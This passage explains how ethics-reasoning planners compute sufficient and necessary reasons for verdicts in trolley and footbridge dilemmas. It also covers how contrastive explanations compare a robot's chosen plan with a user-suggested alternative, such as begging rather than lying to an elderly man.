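1. It writes out the principle for the actions and consequences of the case. If the verdict is "impermissible", it uses the negation of this formula.
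2. It lists every combination of truth values that makes the formula true, and discards impossible ones, such as a consequence that is both good and bad.
3. It reduces each combination to the smallest parts that still guarantee the formula. The parts that are true in the actual case are the sufficient reasons.
4. To find the necessary reasons, it repeats the procedure on the opposite formula and negates the results.

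Lindner and Möllney illustrate this with a trolley case that has one person on each track. Pulling the lever saves person 1 and kills person 2. The do-no-harm principle forbids this, and the only sufficient reason is that the death of person 2 is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Both parts of this reason are also necessary, since the verdict would change if the death were not bad or if pulling the lever did not cause it.

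(As printed, their definition counts a consequence as bad if its utility is above zero. The sign has to be the other way round for the example to work.)

The reasons for permitting the bystander to do nothing are less natural. One sufficient reason is that refraining causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2. This is correct, but nobody would think to mention person 2's survival. Lindner and Möllney therefore add a third kind of reason, adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. It is a necessary reason whose parts all appear in a single sufficient reason. In this case, the only such reason is that refraining does not cause the death of person 1.

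### Two reasons against the push

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, apply this method to whole plans. We can use it to work out why double effect forbids pushing the man off the footbridge. The plan is impermissible if at least one of these statements is true:

- Pushing is bad.
- The man's death is bad and is a means to saving the five.
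- The survival of the five is not good.
- The total utility of the final state is not above zero.

The third statement also covers the condition that the goal must not be bad, because the plan has only one goal fact. The first two statements are true and the others are false, so there are two sufficient reasons. Lindner and colleagues name the same two reasons when they discuss what a program could report to a user about this plan.

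If we leave out the statements that are false in this case, the necessary reasons are "pushing is bad or the man's death is bad" and "pushing is bad or the man's death is a means". Neither is contained in a single sufficient reason, so there is no reason of the third kind. Lindner and Möllney found the same result for a lever that kills two people, where causing either death is enough to make pulling it impermissible. This is another form of overdetermination, with two reasons that each suffice for a verdict instead of two causes that each suffice for an event.

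We can see the effect by changing the model:

| Footbridge model | Sufficient reasons against pushing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As Lindner and colleagues wrote it | Pushing is bad; the death is bad and a means | Impermissible |
| "Push" has a utility of 0 | The death is bad and a means | Impermissible |
| The death and the man's position are separate facts | Pushing is bad | Impermissible |
| Both changes | None | Permissible |

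The program should give both reasons for forbidding the push. If it gave only one, a user might think that removing that reason would make the plan acceptable, and would then be surprised when the program still forbade it.

The two reasons also differ in how much they explain. The program determines by replaying the plan that the man's death is a means. But the modeller specifies that pushing is bad, so the program can't explain to a user why it is. Lindner and Möllney recognise a similar problem, that a listener who doesn't know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death should make an action impermissible. They leave open how the program could answer.

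A reason can be true and still be the wrong one to give. Lindner and Möllney borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. If a robot said it had come because visiting was not bad, or because the visit caused no harm, the friend would hardly be comforted, because he would want to hear that it cared about him.

The method can also be slow. In the case with one person on each track, explaining why the bystander may do nothing is very fast under do-no-harm but takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under double effect. The program lists every sufficient reason, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney expect that faster algorithms exist for simpler principles such as do-no-harm.

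### Comparing a plan with an alternative

A user may already have another plan in mind and want to know why the robot didn't choose it. Krarup and colleagues built a system that answers such questions. They adapt the example of the robot that lies to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. In their version, the man is called Frank and the robot can also beg him. Begging has a neutral value and lying a negative one.

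If the robot plans to lie, for example, a moderator can suggest begging instead. The system adds this suggestion to the planning task as a constraint and runs the same planner again. It checks that the new plan also works in the original task, tests both plans against the principle the moderator has chosen, and combines the reasons into one explanation. Under the deontological principle, it reports that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the second is permissible because begging him is not. The moderator can then suggest further changes.

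This gives the user information that the tests alone don't provide. The do-no-harm and means tests only leave out actions or delete effects, so they would not show that the robot could have achieved the same goal by begging.

Krarup and colleagues assumed that such comparisons help users and planned studies to check this. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) examines how people can use explanations with and without a comparison to understand the ethics of a robot's plans and reports a user study. Explanations that refer to means and side effects may be particularly hard to follow, because only about a third of the justifications in the 2006 experiment could account for people's own judgements about means.

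We could test whether a user has understood a robot's principle by asking her to predict its verdict on a new case, but the footbridge would be a poor choice. With the utilities that Lindner and colleagues use, the deontological principle, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle and double effect all permit the pull and forbid the push, so a user who confused them would still predict correctly. Evan's lever would be a better test. If pulling it counts as neutral, the deontological principle permits him to drop the man in front of the boxcar, while the other two forbid it.
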